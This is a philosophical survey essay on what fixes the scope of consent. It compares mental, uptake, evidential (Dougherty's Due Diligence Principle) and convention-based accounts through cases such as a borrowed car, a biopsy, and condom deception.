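Dougherty offers a solution based on Hallie Liberto's work on promises. Liberto describes Bertha, who posts a letter to Adam promising to be monogamous and then sleeps with her former boyfriend before the letter arrives. Liberto thinks Bertha breaks her promise, even though promises require uptake, because Adam's later reading of the letter means she was already under an obligation. If consent works the same way, Bill was free to use the car on Wednesday because he read the email on Thursday.

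This gives the right answer about Wednesday but weakens the reason for requiring uptake. Liberto notes that if Bertha had intercepted the letter, she would have had no obligation. By the same logic, if Sally recalled her email on Wednesday night, Bill's drive that afternoon would turn out to have wronged her. Renzo denies that people can revoke consent to past conduct, because the receiver could not have respected their wishes at the time. Uptake after the drive also can't have guided Bill. Someone who requires uptake because it guides the receiver would do better to accept that Sally's consent came too late.

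That is easier to accept on the interpretation of duty in *Consent, uptake, and wronging*. If Bill hears nothing and leaves the car alone, Sally loses the chance to lend it, as she would on any theory. If he takes it without hearing from her, he hasn't let her decision guide him, and he plausibly wrongs her. The lost email deprives Sally only of the power to prevent this wrong without his knowledge. That power matters a great deal to the parent at the security camera but would seldom matter to someone lending a car.

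A partly heard answer is more troubling for the uptake requirement. Ichikawa imagines that someone asks to use his back yard the next day to meet a couple of friends. He nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out his words. The asker has good reason to think that he agreed but can't be certain. Ichikawa might have said "yes, but only if it's just you", so the doubt is about scope as well as consent. He thinks that he did consent to the gathering, and that an asker who goes ahead with it without checking is only careless.

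Tadros makes a similar argument about Jones, who mumbles when Smith asks to borrow his shirt. Smith seems right to be unsure whether Jones has consented, but if consent required uptake, Smith could conclude that Jones had not. Dougherty thinks that defenders of the uptake requirement will say that Smith is unsure only whether Jones tried to consent, and that the case alone can't settle the matter.

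Ichikawa's explanation has an advantage, though. Compare two people who go ahead after the train passes, one when the owner said yes and one when he said no. Both take the same risk, but only the second does something the owner refused to allow. If there is a duty not to act without consent and a separate duty to check, the first person breaches only the duty to check, while the second breaches both. If there is a single duty to act only on recognised consent, both people breach it, and the defender of uptake needs some further wrong to explain the difference between them.

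Withdrawing consent raises the opposite problem, because a person who says "stop" should not have to rely on being understood. Ichikawa describes another of Dougherty's cases, in which a department head ends meetings with new staff by saying "I look forward to our next meeting", meaning to withdraw permission to be in the office. Colleagues trick a foreign researcher into believing that he may stay and admire the bookshelves. Dougherty concludes that withdrawal doesn't need uptake. Ichikawa agrees, but doubts that anyone would really withdraw consent with such a remark. A defender of uptake can also agree, and still hold that the receiver must recognize consent for it to take effect.

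### Defective consent

Renzo tries to preserve both the consenter's control and the receiver's responsibility by distinguishing "full-blooded" from "defective" consent. Consent is full-blooded only if the consenter makes the relevant decision and the receiver tracks it by responding to signs of it. The signs need not be communication, since partners or siblings may read each other well enough to know about a decision before the other tries to communicate it.

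A good guess about what someone would want is not enough for full-blooded consent. Renzo discusses a case from the philosopher Mollie Gerver, in which Katya's neighbour is abroad when a hurricane threatens his porch. She can save it only by entering his property, and she infers that he would want her to. Renzo thinks she may go in, but not because she has full-blooded consent. If the neighbour had decided on a whim to keep her out, she would have drawn the same inference, so her conduct doesn't respond to what he actually decided.

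If the consenter decides but the receiver doesn't track her decision, she still gives up her claim against him. He is left with a "moral remainder", such as a duty to apologise, compensate her or explain himself, though she has no right to demand any of these. Renzo compares this to a general who sees his troops about to charge without orders and quickly gives the order to save face. The order binds the troops, but it should have guided their conduct rather than followed it.

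A traditional mental theorist might say that the son owes an apology because he is culpable. Renzo replies with a case in which the son takes the money to prevent some moral tragedy. The son is then not culpable, but he still seems to owe the parent at least an explanation. This supports the idea of a remainder, but it doesn't show that the remainder comes from a defect in the consent, because people often owe an explanation for justified conduct that affects someone else's property.

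On Renzo's view, the consenter's intentions still set the scope of her consent, but consent within that scope can be defective if it isn't communicated. If a host decides to allow a guest's dog but her email telling him so never reaches him, the dog is within the scope of her consent. If he brings it without regard to her wishes, he owes her something that he wouldn't have owed if he had read the email. The distinction doesn't help a guest who brings a Labrador that the host secretly meant to exclude, because even defective consent requires a decision to allow the dog, and she never made one. Renzo suggests in a note that people may also forfeit their claims in some cases where they unintentionally mislead others. This could cover the guest with the Labrador, but Renzo doesn't work out which cases count.

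### Two kinds of consent

Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, argues that each side has identified something that can function as consent, and that their only mistake is assuming that there is just one such thing. Keiser supports this with deliberately simple definitions. A person mentally consents to an act if she is not opposed to it, and behaviourally consents if she does something that signals to the other person that she is not opposed.

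Mental consent and behavioural consent each remove a different moral objection. Having sex with someone who is opposed to it wrongs her, and her mental consent removes that objection. Having sex with someone without enough evidence of her attitude risks wronging her, and taking that risk can be impermissible even if she turns out to be willing. Her behavioural consent removes this second objection by supplying the evidence. Keiser rejects hybrid theories, which define consent as a mental state plus behaviour, because they merge two ways of making an act permissible that work independently and matter to different degrees in different contexts.

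This explains why people disagree about Joyride. Joyrider does nothing that Anarchist opposes but takes an unjustified risk of doing something Anarchist opposes. Dougherty also gives private willingness some weight in deciding how serious a wrong is. According to Ichikawa, Dougherty thinks universities should punish sex without any expression of consent less harshly if the other person privately welcomed it than if they did not intend to permit it.

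If Keiser is right, a single consent can have both a mental scope, which contains the acts the consenter doesn't oppose, and a behavioural scope, which contains the acts her behaviour signals she doesn't oppose. When a host says "bring your dog" but secretly objects to Labradors, bringing a Labrador is within the behavioural scope but outside the mental one. A guest who brings one has not been reckless, but he still does something she opposes. Whether he may bring the dog then depends on how much her unspoken opposition counts in that setting. It plausibly counts for less with a dog in a summer house than with sex.

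## The view that evidence of intention fixes the scope

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty argues that consent is behaviour that expresses the consenter's will for how someone else acts, and that certain evidence about how to interpret this behaviour fixes the consent's scope. The account starts from exchanges like one between a host who finds a Labrador in her summer house and the guest who brought it. If the host demands an explanation, "You told me to bring him" is a much better answer than "I had a feeling you wouldn't mind." On this account, consent is public but doesn't need uptake. Dougherty also drops the Intention Condition because of the mistake objection.

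### Consent as a justification

Dougherty supports the account mainly with the Interpersonal Justification Argument, according to which consent matters morally because the receiver can cite it to justify his conduct to the person who gave it. Ichikawa gives the example of someone who takes a dog out of its owner's house because she asked him to walk it. If she later complains, he can remind her of her request. This answer works because he is appealing to her will rather than to his opinion of what would be good for her or the dog.

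On this view, consent must be behaviour, because a receiver can't cite a decision that the consenter kept to herself. The argument extends to scope because, when he cites her behaviour, he relies on an interpretation of what she meant it to cover, which she may dispute. He can answer her only with evidence that she too must accept as relevant, so the acts within scope are those he could defend to her with such evidence.

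A mental theorist will reject the starting point. Renzo's parent at the security camera wants the son not to be a thief, and this has nothing to do with what the son could say in his own defence. Theorists who require uptake accept the starting point but think it supports their view. Danielle Bromwich, who defends a communicative view with Millum, makes this objection in a 2023 review of *The Scope of Consent*. Suppose an owner leaves a friend a note saying he may borrow her car, but the note falls behind a shelf before he reads it. Dougherty thinks the owner has consented. Bromwich replies that the friend has no good reason to believe he may take the car, so he can't justify taking it. Woodard agrees that nobody can plausibly justify acting on consent they didn't know about.

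Dougherty's best answer separates the justification that exists from the reason the friend acted on. If he takes the car and finds the note a week later, he can show it to her, and she would find it hard to claim that he took the car without her consent. She could still complain that he didn't care whether she agreed, and the account allows for this complaint because Dougherty recognises acting with disregard as a wrong distinct from acting without consent. But this answer shows only that the argument is compatible with rejecting uptake. Bromwich points out that Dougherty prefers the evidential account to the communicative one because it gives more intuitive results in particular cases, which makes counterexamples especially damaging.

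### Permissions and directives

Dougherty holds that people can consent by expressing permission or by issuing a directive. A person expresses permission when she deliberately behaves in a way that indicates she is releasing someone from a duty, for example by saying "you may use my car". She issues a directive when she deliberately addresses a request, an invitation or an order to him, such as "please walk my dog". She need not mention duties or think about them.

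In Patriarchal Marriage, the wife believes her husband needs no permission to have sex with her, so she can't be expressing permission when she invites him to. On Dougherty's view, her invitation is a directive that is itself consent. As Bromwich observes, this view implies that a person can give consent without understanding that she is giving it, which most writers on consent deny.

Directing someone to do something doesn't always amount to consenting to it. Ichikawa recounts Dougherty's case of a monarch who owns every swan in the kingdom and orders a subject to kill one, adding that the subject does not have permission to do so. The monarch wants to trap him into treason, since he must either disobey a royal order or damage royal property. The order expresses what the monarch wants him to do, but the monarch has also explicitly kept him under a duty not to do it.

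Ichikawa doubts that permissions and directives have as much in common as Dougherty claims. Dougherty says both express the consenter's will for how the receiver acts. But someone can permit a guest to enter her flat while hoping he stays away, and in one of Dougherty's own examples a person gives a permission along with an instruction not to use it. In such a case, she wills that the guest no longer have a duty to keep out, which differs from willing that he come in.

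The objection is sound, but Dougherty can accommodate it by keeping both ways of consenting and dropping the claim that they express the same kind of will. He can keep both because "you said I could" and "you asked me to" are both good answers to a complaint, even if they appeal to different things that the consenter willed. The resulting theory is less unified, since only their role in justification connects the two ways of consenting.

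### The Due Diligence Principle

Once someone has consented in either way, the Due Diligence Principle determines which acts her consent covers. An act A by the receiver, Y, is within the scope of X's consent at a particular time if and only if:

1. X is giving consent at that time, or gave it earlier and hasn't revoked it.
2. The available reliable evidence at that time gives enough support to reading X as intending her consent-giving behaviour to cover Y's doing A.
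3. The enhanced reliable evidence at that time also gives enough support to that reading.

The principle refers to the consenter's intention, but the evidence of that intention fixes the scope of consent, even when the evidence is misleading. A host who says "bring your dog" while secretly excluding Labradors has given a guest who owns a Labrador excellent evidence that she means to include his dog. If he has no reason to investigate further, the dog is within the scope of her consent. The principle also covers limits that nobody mentions. In Bromwich's example, someone who borrows a new car may run errands in it but may not enter it in a demolition derby. Neither person has to say so, because what they know about new cars and their owners supports this reading.

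Dougherty's example of a patient who agrees to a procedure in faltering English illustrates the different kinds of evidence. Suppose the procedure is a biopsy. The doctor's *available* evidence includes the patient's words, her hesitation and what he knows about her medical history. The *enhanced* evidence is what he would have if he did all the investigating he ought to do. He might call an interpreter, for example, or ask the patient to describe the procedure in her own words.

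Evidence is *reliable* only if both people must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. The patient must accept that her answer to "do you understand that I will cut the skin?" bears on what she agreed to, but she need not accept a doctor's private theory that patients who smile are agreeing to everything. Customs, the course of the conversation and facts about the patient can all count as evidence. Dougherty writes, "No evidential source is privileged, and each is defeasible."

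The requirements on available and enhanced evidence prevent different mistakes. If the patient's answer leaves it unclear whether she means the biopsy or only a blood test, the available evidence is too weak, even if an interpreter would confirm that she means the biopsy. If her answer sounds clear but an interpreter would reveal that she has confused the two procedures, the available evidence may be strong enough but the enhanced evidence is not. In both cases, the biopsy is outside the scope of her consent.

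Reviewers describe available evidence differently. Ichikawa takes it to be all the relevant evidence the receiver has. Woodard and Bromwich say it can include evidence he isn't yet aware of, and Woodard suggests it may be whatever he is in a position to know. The note behind the shelf can support the friend's use of the car only on the broader reading.

### How the stakes raise the evidence needed

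How much evidence the receiver needs depends partly on what would happen if he misunderstood. Dougherty (2018), in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, had already tied the amount of investigation required to the stakes, contrasting minor uses of someone's property with invasive surgery. It also depends on how burdensome investigating would be. Someone with good evidence may have done enough if finding out more would be onerous, but he must investigate further if doing so would be no burden.

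A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Dougherty's own, shows how this could work. Let p be the probability that the consenter meant to cover the act. Acting on a right guess gains B, acting on a wrong guess costs H, and leaving things alone gains and costs nothing. The expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive only when

p > H/(H + B).

Suppose a woman gestures at her desk and tells a colleague to help himself, and he wonders whether she means to include her pen. If she doesn't, taking it would annoy her slightly, so let H be 1. If she does, taking it would save him a walk to the stationery cupboard, so let B also be 1. The threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent, so he may take the pen if it is more likely than not that she meant to include it.

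For the biopsy, let H be 95, because cutting into someone who has not agreed to it is a grave harm. Let B be 5, the gain from sparing a willing patient a delay. The threshold is 95/(95 + 5), or 95 per cent. A doctor who is 90 per cent sure has much better evidence than the colleague needs, but still not enough. Only the ratio of H to B affects the result.

On the same figures, a doctor may have to investigate even above the threshold. If he can learn the truth by accepting a burden of c, checking is better than acting at once whenever c is less than (1 − p)H. At 96 per cent certainty, this limit is 0.04 × 95, or 3.8, which is most of the biopsy's benefit. He should therefore call an interpreter unless doing so is very burdensome. The colleague who is 96 per cent sure about the pen should check only if the burden is less than 0.04.

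Someone who takes rights seriously may reject this weighing altogether. Suppose the colleague badly needs a pen, so that B is 9. The threshold falls to 10 per cent, and under the formula he should take the pen even if she very probably meant to exclude it. But his need is not evidence of what she permitted, and a right to one's own things is supposed to hold against people who would gain by taking them.

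A high probability of consent doesn't create a permission either. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger describes a case in which a nurse gives a doctor a signed consent form and says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor agreed. Bolinger thinks that if the doctor operates, she is blameless but violates the patient's rights and owes compensation. Dougherty's principle implies the same, because the patient never consented and the doctor's evidence, however strong, can't make up for that.

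Bolinger's more cautious use of the stakes avoids some of these problems. Bolinger requires a receiver to look for more evidence when a mistake would be costly and most of the cost would fall on the consenter. For example, friendliness and apparent flirting are weak signs that someone will agree to intimacy, and the receiver must not rely on them because he can simply ask. This requirement protects the consenter, and the receiver's own gain doesn't reduce the evidence he needs.

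It is still an open question whether the stakes affect what she permitted or only what he may do without checking. *Summary of 'The Epistemology of Consent' by Alexander Guerrero* (2019) recounts a case of Guerrero's that makes the difference clear. Jack and Jill each investigate whether a house is empty by asking the neighbours, knocking, looking inside and coming back a week later. Jack is counting the town's residents, while Jill will demolish the house if nobody lives there. Jack has plausibly done enough, but it is less clear that Jill has.

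Guerrero thinks either that higher stakes make it harder to be justified in believing something, or that they make it harder to act permissibly on a justified belief. Either way, the stakes don't affect whether anyone lives in the house. The Due Diligence Principle goes further, because it says that the stakes help determine the scope of consent itself. Dougherty needs the Interpersonal Justification Argument to explain why the stakes affect the scope of consent when they don't affect whether anyone lives in the house.

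### Investigation that seems to create consent

Ichikawa argues that this feature of the principle has a strange result. Suppose the patient with faltering English intends to agree to the biopsy, but her doctor's evidence of this is too weak. One would expect him to wonder whether she has consented. Under the principle, he should instead be confident that she has not, because weak evidence is enough to put the biopsy outside the scope of her consent.

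He then investigates, perhaps without speaking to her again, since he might learn from other people how she usually talks and how well she knows medical terms. If this gives him enough evidence of what she meant, the biopsy comes within the scope of her consent, although it was outside the scope when she spoke and she has done nothing since. His investigation seems to have created a permission when it should only have discovered one.

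The case of the back yard and the passing train raises the same problem. The train drowned out the owner's yes, so the principle, as Ichikawa reads it, implies that the friend has no permission for the gathering. If a neighbour who was standing closer then reports hearing an unqualified yes, the gathering comes within the scope of the owner's consent, perhaps hours after the owner has left town.

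One reply is that checking often makes an act permissible. A driver may not overtake on a bend until she can see that the road is clear, even if it was clear all along. Similarly, a doctor may not cut until he can justify it to the patient. The comparison makes it less strange that a permission should depend on what someone has found out. But the driver's checking doesn't clear the road, and Ichikawa can say that the doctor's investigation doesn't change what the patient agreed to either.

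Dougherty has a better reply if available evidence is read more broadly, to include whatever the receiver is in a position to know. The facts about how the patient talks may then have supported the biopsy from the start, and the doctor's investigation only reveals a permission he already had. But a doctor who cuts without asking may then also be acting within the scope of the patient's consent, provided the evidence was there to find. To explain what that doctor does wrong, Dougherty would need a separate duty to investigate, which Ichikawa proposes.

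In *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, an article about university rules that require people to express sexual consent clearly, Dougherty defends a Duty of Due Diligence. Under this duty, a person who needs someone's consent to an act must either refrain from the act or adequately investigate whether she is willing. Dougherty argues that respect requires this, because someone who goes ahead without checking acts as though he would be prepared to do so against her will. The article is neutral about whether consent is mental or behavioural, so theorists on either side can accept the duty.

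Dougherty also argues against judging conduct by the agent's evidence alone. He compares encounters in which a nervous, inexperienced person doesn't make clear what they are willing to do. In each, their partner thinks they are probably willing, is afraid to ask, and has sex with them. One person is willing but doesn't say so, another tries to say so but is unclear, and a third is unwilling. The partners all have similar evidence, but only the last has sex with someone against that person's will, which is a much more serious wrong.

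Dougherty can accept this and still defend the later principle, since two acts can both be outside the scope of consent without being equally wrong. Compensation is a better test. Suppose the owner of the back yard did say yes, the friend went ahead without checking, and the visitors' chairs left marks on the grass. If the gathering was outside the scope of his consent, the visitors trespassed and he can claim compensation from the friend even for ordinary wear. It seems more accurate to say that the friend owes him an apology for not checking but nothing for the grass, which favours a separate duty to investigate.

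### Jade and Sam

Ichikawa's other main case concerns prejudice. Jade is a trans woman, and strangers don't usually realise that she is trans. She meets Sam while dancing at a club, and his behaviour unambiguously expresses his wish that she kiss him. In 2013, Dougherty argued that sex is not consensual if it has a "dealbreaker", a feature to which one person's will is opposed. If Sam privately did not want to kiss trans women, that view would imply that Jade kissed him without his consent.

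The Due Diligence Principle gives less weight to Sam's private attitudes, but Ichikawa thinks it has a worse result. Jade may know that some strangers on a dance floor have this prejudice, and she can't tell whether Sam is one of them. If her evidence leaves open a reasonable possibility that he is, it may not sufficiently support the conclusion that he means to include her. The kiss would then be outside the scope of his consent, and she would assault him by doing what he asked, even if he was happy to kiss a trans woman. Ichikawa also worries that such a view reinforces the harmful stereotype of trans people as deceivers.

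The problem arises in medicine as well as sex. Suppose a doctor with a foreign degree and a domestic licence works where many people are xenophobic. Unless he finds out whether each patient is willing to have a foreign-trained doctor, his operations could count as assaults, even on patients who don't care where he trained.

Dougherty could say that evidence may be sufficient without ruling out every other possibility. This deals with rare prejudices but not with common ones, and it gives Jade less protection the more prejudiced the people around her are. A more promising defence is the requirement of reliability, which says that evidence counts only if both people must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. Jade can deny that other people's prejudice bears on how she should interpret Sam's invitation, because he addressed it to her and can say so if he wants to make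 an exception she has no reason to expect from him.

This defence gives the right verdict, but it depends on a moral judgement that isn't part of the principle. Suppose a surgeon works where many patients refuse blood transfusions for religious reasons. He ought to ask each patient about transfusions, although his evidence, like Jade's, is statistical evidence about a population. A defender could say that the surgeon should ask because the refusal concerns what goes into patients' bodies, while nobody should have to ask whether others object to the kind of person she is. But this distinction comes from a view about equality and fair burdens, not from the concept of evidence alone.

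### Scope, permissible action and guidance

Woodard worries that the Due Diligence Principle confuses the scope of consent with whether it was permissible to act on apparent consent. A receiver may have consent but be unable to justify his conduct because he lacked evidence of the consent. He may also be unable to justify it because he coerced the consenter, as Dougherty acknowledges. An argument based only on whether he can justify himself to her doesn't distinguish these failures from exceeding the scope of consent. Guerrero thinks people debating consent often make this kind of mistake, treating questions about what someone must know before acting as questions about what consent is.

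The test can also favour either side. Woodard imagines a receiver who protests that he acted properly on his evidence and that the consenter should have disclosed such specific preferences. Another receiver might say that evidence he didn't gather would have supported him. The parties disagree about whether these are good justifications or only excuses.

Dougherty can reply that the principle concerns evidence about what the consenter meant. It isn't a general test of permissible action, so consensual acts can still be wrong for other reasons. Coercion can be treated as affecting the validity of consent rather than its scope. The difficulty arises only when a receiver lacks evidence of what the consenter actually meant to permit. Bolinger notes that a theory can say either that such a receiver has no permission or that the receiver has permission but is blameworthy for relying on it. The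 marks on the grass give some reason to prefer the second description, and the Interpersonal Justification Argument doesn't rule it out.

Woodard also objects that the principle gives people little guidance. To apply it, they must know what evidence it is reasonable to accept, how serious a mistake would be and how burdensome it would be to investigate. They must then weigh customs, past dealings and facts about personality. Dougherty stipulates many of these facts in his examples, and Woodard compares the reader to an examiner with the answer key. People in a real dispute aren't given these facts and are likely to disagree about what was reasonable.

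Bromwich also objects that the principle explains too little because it doesn't specify what counts as an adequate investigation or a high-stakes decision. Anyone who applies it must rely on intuitions about both. Dougherty concedes that the notion of what people must reasonably accept does "a lot of heavy lifting" and makes the principle less explanatory.

The best reply to Woodard is that a principle can correctly describe what fixes scope even if people don't use it to decide what to do. A guest who is unsure about his dog can ask his host or leave the dog at home without calculating anything. The principle also gives people in a dispute something more definite to argue about than what was in the host's mind: what she said, what the guest already knew and whether he should have asked.

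This helps most when asking is easy, and least when the host is unreachable or when the dispute begins after the guest has left and the two of them disagree about which evidence counts. For example, a guest who brought his partner may cite the local custom, and the host may reply that she had never heard of it. Under Dougherty's principle, the custom counts as evidence if she must reasonably accept that it bears on what she meant. Whether she must accept this depends on why a shared practice should bind someone who doesn't know about it.

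## The view that convention and conversational context fix the scope

If consent works like language, a custom could bind a host who has never heard of it. A speaker chooses her words but not what they mean. If she thinks "fortnight" means a month and tells a guest he may stay for a fortnight, she has offered him two weeks. Those who explain scope by convention think that it also settles much of what a consenter leaves unsaid. Shared practices determine what a short answer permits, and what the two people have already said and done makes the answer more precise.

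Dougherty treats a local custom only as evidence of what the host meant, whereas on the conventional view the custom itself partly determines what she permits by her words.

### "Make yourself at home"

One review of Dougherty's book begins with a host who invites a visitor in as she is going out and tells him to make himself at home. In his own home, he puts his feet on the coffee table. May he do that in hers? If she later finds biscuit crumbs in her bed, can he reply that she told him to make himself at home?

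Taken literally, her words would allow both, and would let him repaint the hall as well. Pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, helps to explain why nobody takes them that way.

The common ground of a conversation is the information the people in it mutually take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) distinguishes this from information people merely share. If Betty sends Fred and Barney separate emails saying she will be in town, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly, her visit becomes common ground. The host and her visitor likewise take for granted that the house is hers, that she is coming back, and that people say "make yourself at home" to put visitors at ease.

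A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted in saying something else. People say "make yourself at home" only to someone who is not at home, so a host who says it presupposes that the guest is a visitor. The host can't plausibly be releasing the guest from all of a visitor's duties.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. When the host mentions that she is going out and adds "but make yourself at home", she conveys that the visitor may stay after she leaves, though she never says so. Her most important permission is therefore an implicature, and she could cancel it by adding "until I leave".

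The case of the crumbs is the easier one. In most circles, people assume that a host's bedroom is private, so her bed is outside the scope of her consent. If she had told him that he would be sleeping there while she was away, the same words would have given him permission to use the bed, though perhaps not to eat biscuits in it.

The coffee table is harder because households differ. If the host put her own feet on it while they were talking, her habit is common ground, and her guest is probably allowed to do the same. If he knows of the habit only because a friend told him, and she doesn't know that he knows, it is not common ground, so she could not have been relying on it when she spoke.

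### Valid consent to a different act

In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) use convention to explain why some lies lead to nonconsensual sex and others do not. They reject Dougherty's 2013 claim that deception about any dealbreaker makes consent invalid. In Dougherty's example, he loathes chihuahuas, and his friend Aisha, who knows this, asks to keep her dog at his house. She says it is a Great Dane, he agrees, and she brings a chihuahua. Dougherty concludes that his consent was invalid. Tilton and Ichikawa think that he validly consented to having a Great Dane in his house, and that Aisha did something other than what he consented to.

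They argue for this with the case of Evelyn, who agrees to sex with Bryson using a condom. Bryson has lied about being willing to wear one, and he takes it off without her noticing. If he had changed his mind after lying and kept it on, he would not have violated her sexual rights, because they would have had the sex she agreed to. Her consent must therefore have been valid consent to something. If he had instead been sincere when they agreed and decided only later to take the condom off, he would have violated her consent just as he does in the original case.

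The law draws a similar distinction between two kinds of fraud. Someone who signs a contract believing it is a Christmas card is deceived about what she is doing. Someone who signs away her house because of a lie about the bank knows what she is doing but is deceived about the reasons for it. Tilton and Ichikawa think Evelyn is like the person who believes she is signing a Christmas card.

This explanation works only if something determines which facts are part of the act a person agrees to. If Evelyn's yes covers only sex with a condom, one could ask why Shondra's yes doesn't cover only sex with someone who likes her daughter's art. Tilton and Ichikawa answer that convention sets the default, and they apply this to four cases in which the deceived person would have refused if they had known the truth.

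| Deception | What a plain yes covers by default | Did the person consent to what happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Don disguises himself as Thea's husband | Sex with her husband | No |
| Bryson secretly takes off the condom | Sex with a condom that stays on | No |
| Franklin falsely says on a dating app that he wants a long-term partner | Sex, whatever Franklin is looking for | Yes |
| Caroline pretends to like Shondra's daughter's art | Sex, even if the compliment was only polite | Yes |

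Shondra can change the default by saying that she will sleep only with someone who likes the art. If Caroline then lied to meet that condition, she would act without Shondra's consent. When Franklin lies to George, the man he met on the app, the default implies only that George consented to the sex, not that the lie was acceptable. Tilton and Ichikawa leave open whether some lies can also make consent invalid, and suggest that a surgeon's lie about the need for an operation might.

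Conventions can be very detailed. In another of their cases, Ravi walks Laura home after a first date and asks if he may kiss her, and she says, "I'd like that". Neither of them says anything more specific, but by the conventions of their community he may kiss her on the lips and put his hands on her face, and he may not touch her breasts.

The conventions also vary from object to object. If Evelyn hands Bryson a condom as they undress, she limits her consent to sex with a condom. If she hands him a stormtrooper helmet, she may be asking him to wear it, but he doesn't violate her consent by taking it off halfway through. No convention makes wearing the helmet a condition of her consent, so she would have to say so if she wanted it to be one.

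Tilton and Ichikawa also consider a version of the condom case in which Evelyn finds out about the missing condom afterwards and doesn't mind, since she would have agreed if Bryson had asked. They think that he still violated her consent. The dealbreaker view implies that he did not, because the missing condom would not have changed her decision. Their verdict is better, because being disposed to agree to something is different from having agreed to it. But they admit that they have no full account of how convention determines the content of consent.

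### Consent against a set of alternatives

A conversation also limits the options people consider. Hodges (2020), in *Consent and Concepts*, compares consenting with preferring. "John prefers Thai food" is incomplete until we know what he prefers it to, and we can usually infer this from the context, for example when friends are deciding what to order. Hodges thinks consent is likewise a relation between a person, an option and a set of alternatives.

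In Hodges's main example, John has cancer. His doctor offers him painful radiation therapy or no treatment, and he agrees to the radiation. Later he learns that surgery would have been just as effective and far less painful. Before he learned this, he would have said he had consented to radiation, but now he could reasonably say he had not, because he didn't know all the options.

Hodges can accept both answers. When the only alternative was no treatment, John's claim meant that he consented to radiation *rather than no treatment*, which is true. Once surgery is also an alternative, the claim means that he consented to radiation *rather than surgery or no treatment*, which is false.

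This explains why both answers sound right, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor wronged John, since the radiation was the same either way. Hodges's provisional definition of consent is more helpful here. On this definition, a person consents to something when, by communicating an intention to do so, she gives up a right to object in *some* of the situations in which it happens. John then can't complain that the doctor treated him when she could have left him untreated, but he may still be able to complain that she used radiation when surgery was available. How serious that complaint is depends on what the doctor should have told him.

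Alternatives can also affect which features of an act the consent covers. Hodges points out that a person can consent to be driven *home* without consenting to be *driven* home. If her friends are asking where she wants to go next, her yes applies only to the destination, and she can still insist on walking.

On the basic model, the consenter's intentions do not settle the alternatives by themselves. Hodges accepts that she may therefore not know what she is consenting to, and may even believe that she is consenting to something else. Anyone who values consent because it gives people control will find this hard to accept. Hodges suggests two ways to avoid it. The consenter's consent could misfire, and so permit nothing, when the alternatives she has in mind differ from those in the conversation, or her intentions could help to select the alternatives. Both give her back some control, but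 a receiver who has followed the conversation correctly could then still be wrong about what he may do.

### Consent as a continuing negotiation

In most of these examples, one person asks a question and another answers it. The philosopher Quill Kukla thinks this pattern leaves out most of what people say when they negotiate about sex. According to *Kukla on Sexual Negotiation (I)* (2019), a summary of Kukla's article "That's What She Said", treating consent and refusal as the only responses to a request would "flatten the communicative terrain" between two people. The Blog of the APA's *The Limits of Consent in Sexual Ethics* (2019) reports that Kukla prefers invitations and gifts as models of sexual encounters.

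Kukla uses "consent" narrowly, for a reply to a request, and *The Pragmatic Structure of Refusal* likewise treats it as the positive reply to a request for permission. In the broader sense that most writers on scope use, a host who invites a guest without being asked also consents to his visit. Kukla's point about negotiation matters in either sense, because permission can grow and shrink over many exchanges, with no single remark stating everything it covers. For example, a visitor asks if he may make tea, and the host points out the biscuits. When he carries his cup towards the study, she says she'd rather he stayed out of there.

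People don't usually renew their permission at every step, though. In the 2025 conference paper *Communicating Sexual Consent*, Bogdan objects that Kukla's model still requires people to restate their consent, even if only indirectly. Bogdan sides with Tilton and Ichikawa and proposes that consent often works as an unchallenged presupposition in the common ground. Both people take it for granted, and it guides what each expects and may do. This would explain why a guest who has used the kitchen all week needn't ask again before making breakfast on Friday.

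The proposal explains how a permission lasts better than how one begins. Common ground can contain falsehoods, since two people can take it for granted that Napoleon was Greek. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, which Bogdan draws on, they need only accept such a claim for the purposes of the conversation, without believing it. Suppose a visitor behaves as though the host had offered him her bed, and she is too embarrassed to correct him. They may both carry on as if she had made the offer, even though she never did.

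The problem is worse when one party has power over the other. Ellefson (2019), in *Communicative Context and Normativity*, argues that social power affects what enters the common ground and who can change it. A landlord who talks as though his tenant had agreed to unannounced visits may make this their working assumption because she is afraid to object. If an unchallenged presupposition were enough for consent, he could obtain her consent by intimidating her into silence. Bogdan's proposal therefore needs a further condition on how the presupposition came about.

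### Signalling departures from the background

Because so much is left unsaid when people give consent, a consenter who wants her permission to depart from the shared background should signal that. This principle underlies Manson's discussion of the patient who does not mention her phobia of Scottish things.

Tilton and Ichikawa defend a similar rule. They hold that conventional expectations don't bind people with unconventional preferences, but that such people have to make their preferences explicit, though not necessarily at the moment of consent. Suppose Evelyn tells Bryson early in the evening that she always uses condoms. She has not yet consented to anything or imposed a condition, and she could still make an exception. But if she later says yes without mentioning condoms, her earlier remark limits what she agrees to.

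A Canadian appeal court reasoned in a similar way in *R. v. Kirkpatrick* (2020). A woman said she had told a man that she insisted on condoms. They had sex with one. Later that night they had sex again in the dark without discussing it, and he did not wear one. The court held that, if her account was true, she had consented only to sex with a condom, and it overturned his acquittal. Tilton and Ichikawa explain the ruling by appeal to a convention that people's requirements for safe sex stay the same over short periods.

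The principle is fairest if it applies to both people. A borrower who wants to enter a friend's car in a demolition derby should say so, just as an owner should say so if she objects to ordinary errands. Even then, as Tilton and Ichikawa acknowledge, life is harder for people who don't fit the standard conventions, because they have more to explain. The principle also becomes less plausible when speaking up is dangerous or humiliating.

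### Unjust, unknown and disputed conventions

Ichikawa criticised Dougherty's principle because it made the scope of Sam's consent to Jade's kiss depend on how prejudiced other people are. The view he defends with Tilton faces a similar problem. Suppose that, in some community, an unqualified yes to sex conventionally covers only partners who are not trans. A trans woman there would have to reveal that she is trans before having sex, a duty other people would not have. Revealing this could expose her to violence.

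Tilton and Ichikawa accept this consequence. They condemn such conventions, but think that a bad convention affects the meaning of a yes as much as a good one does. They see it as an advantage of their view that it explains part of what makes these conventions unjust. They think that in their own social circles, being trans makes no more difference to what a plain yes covers than being born in Idaho does.

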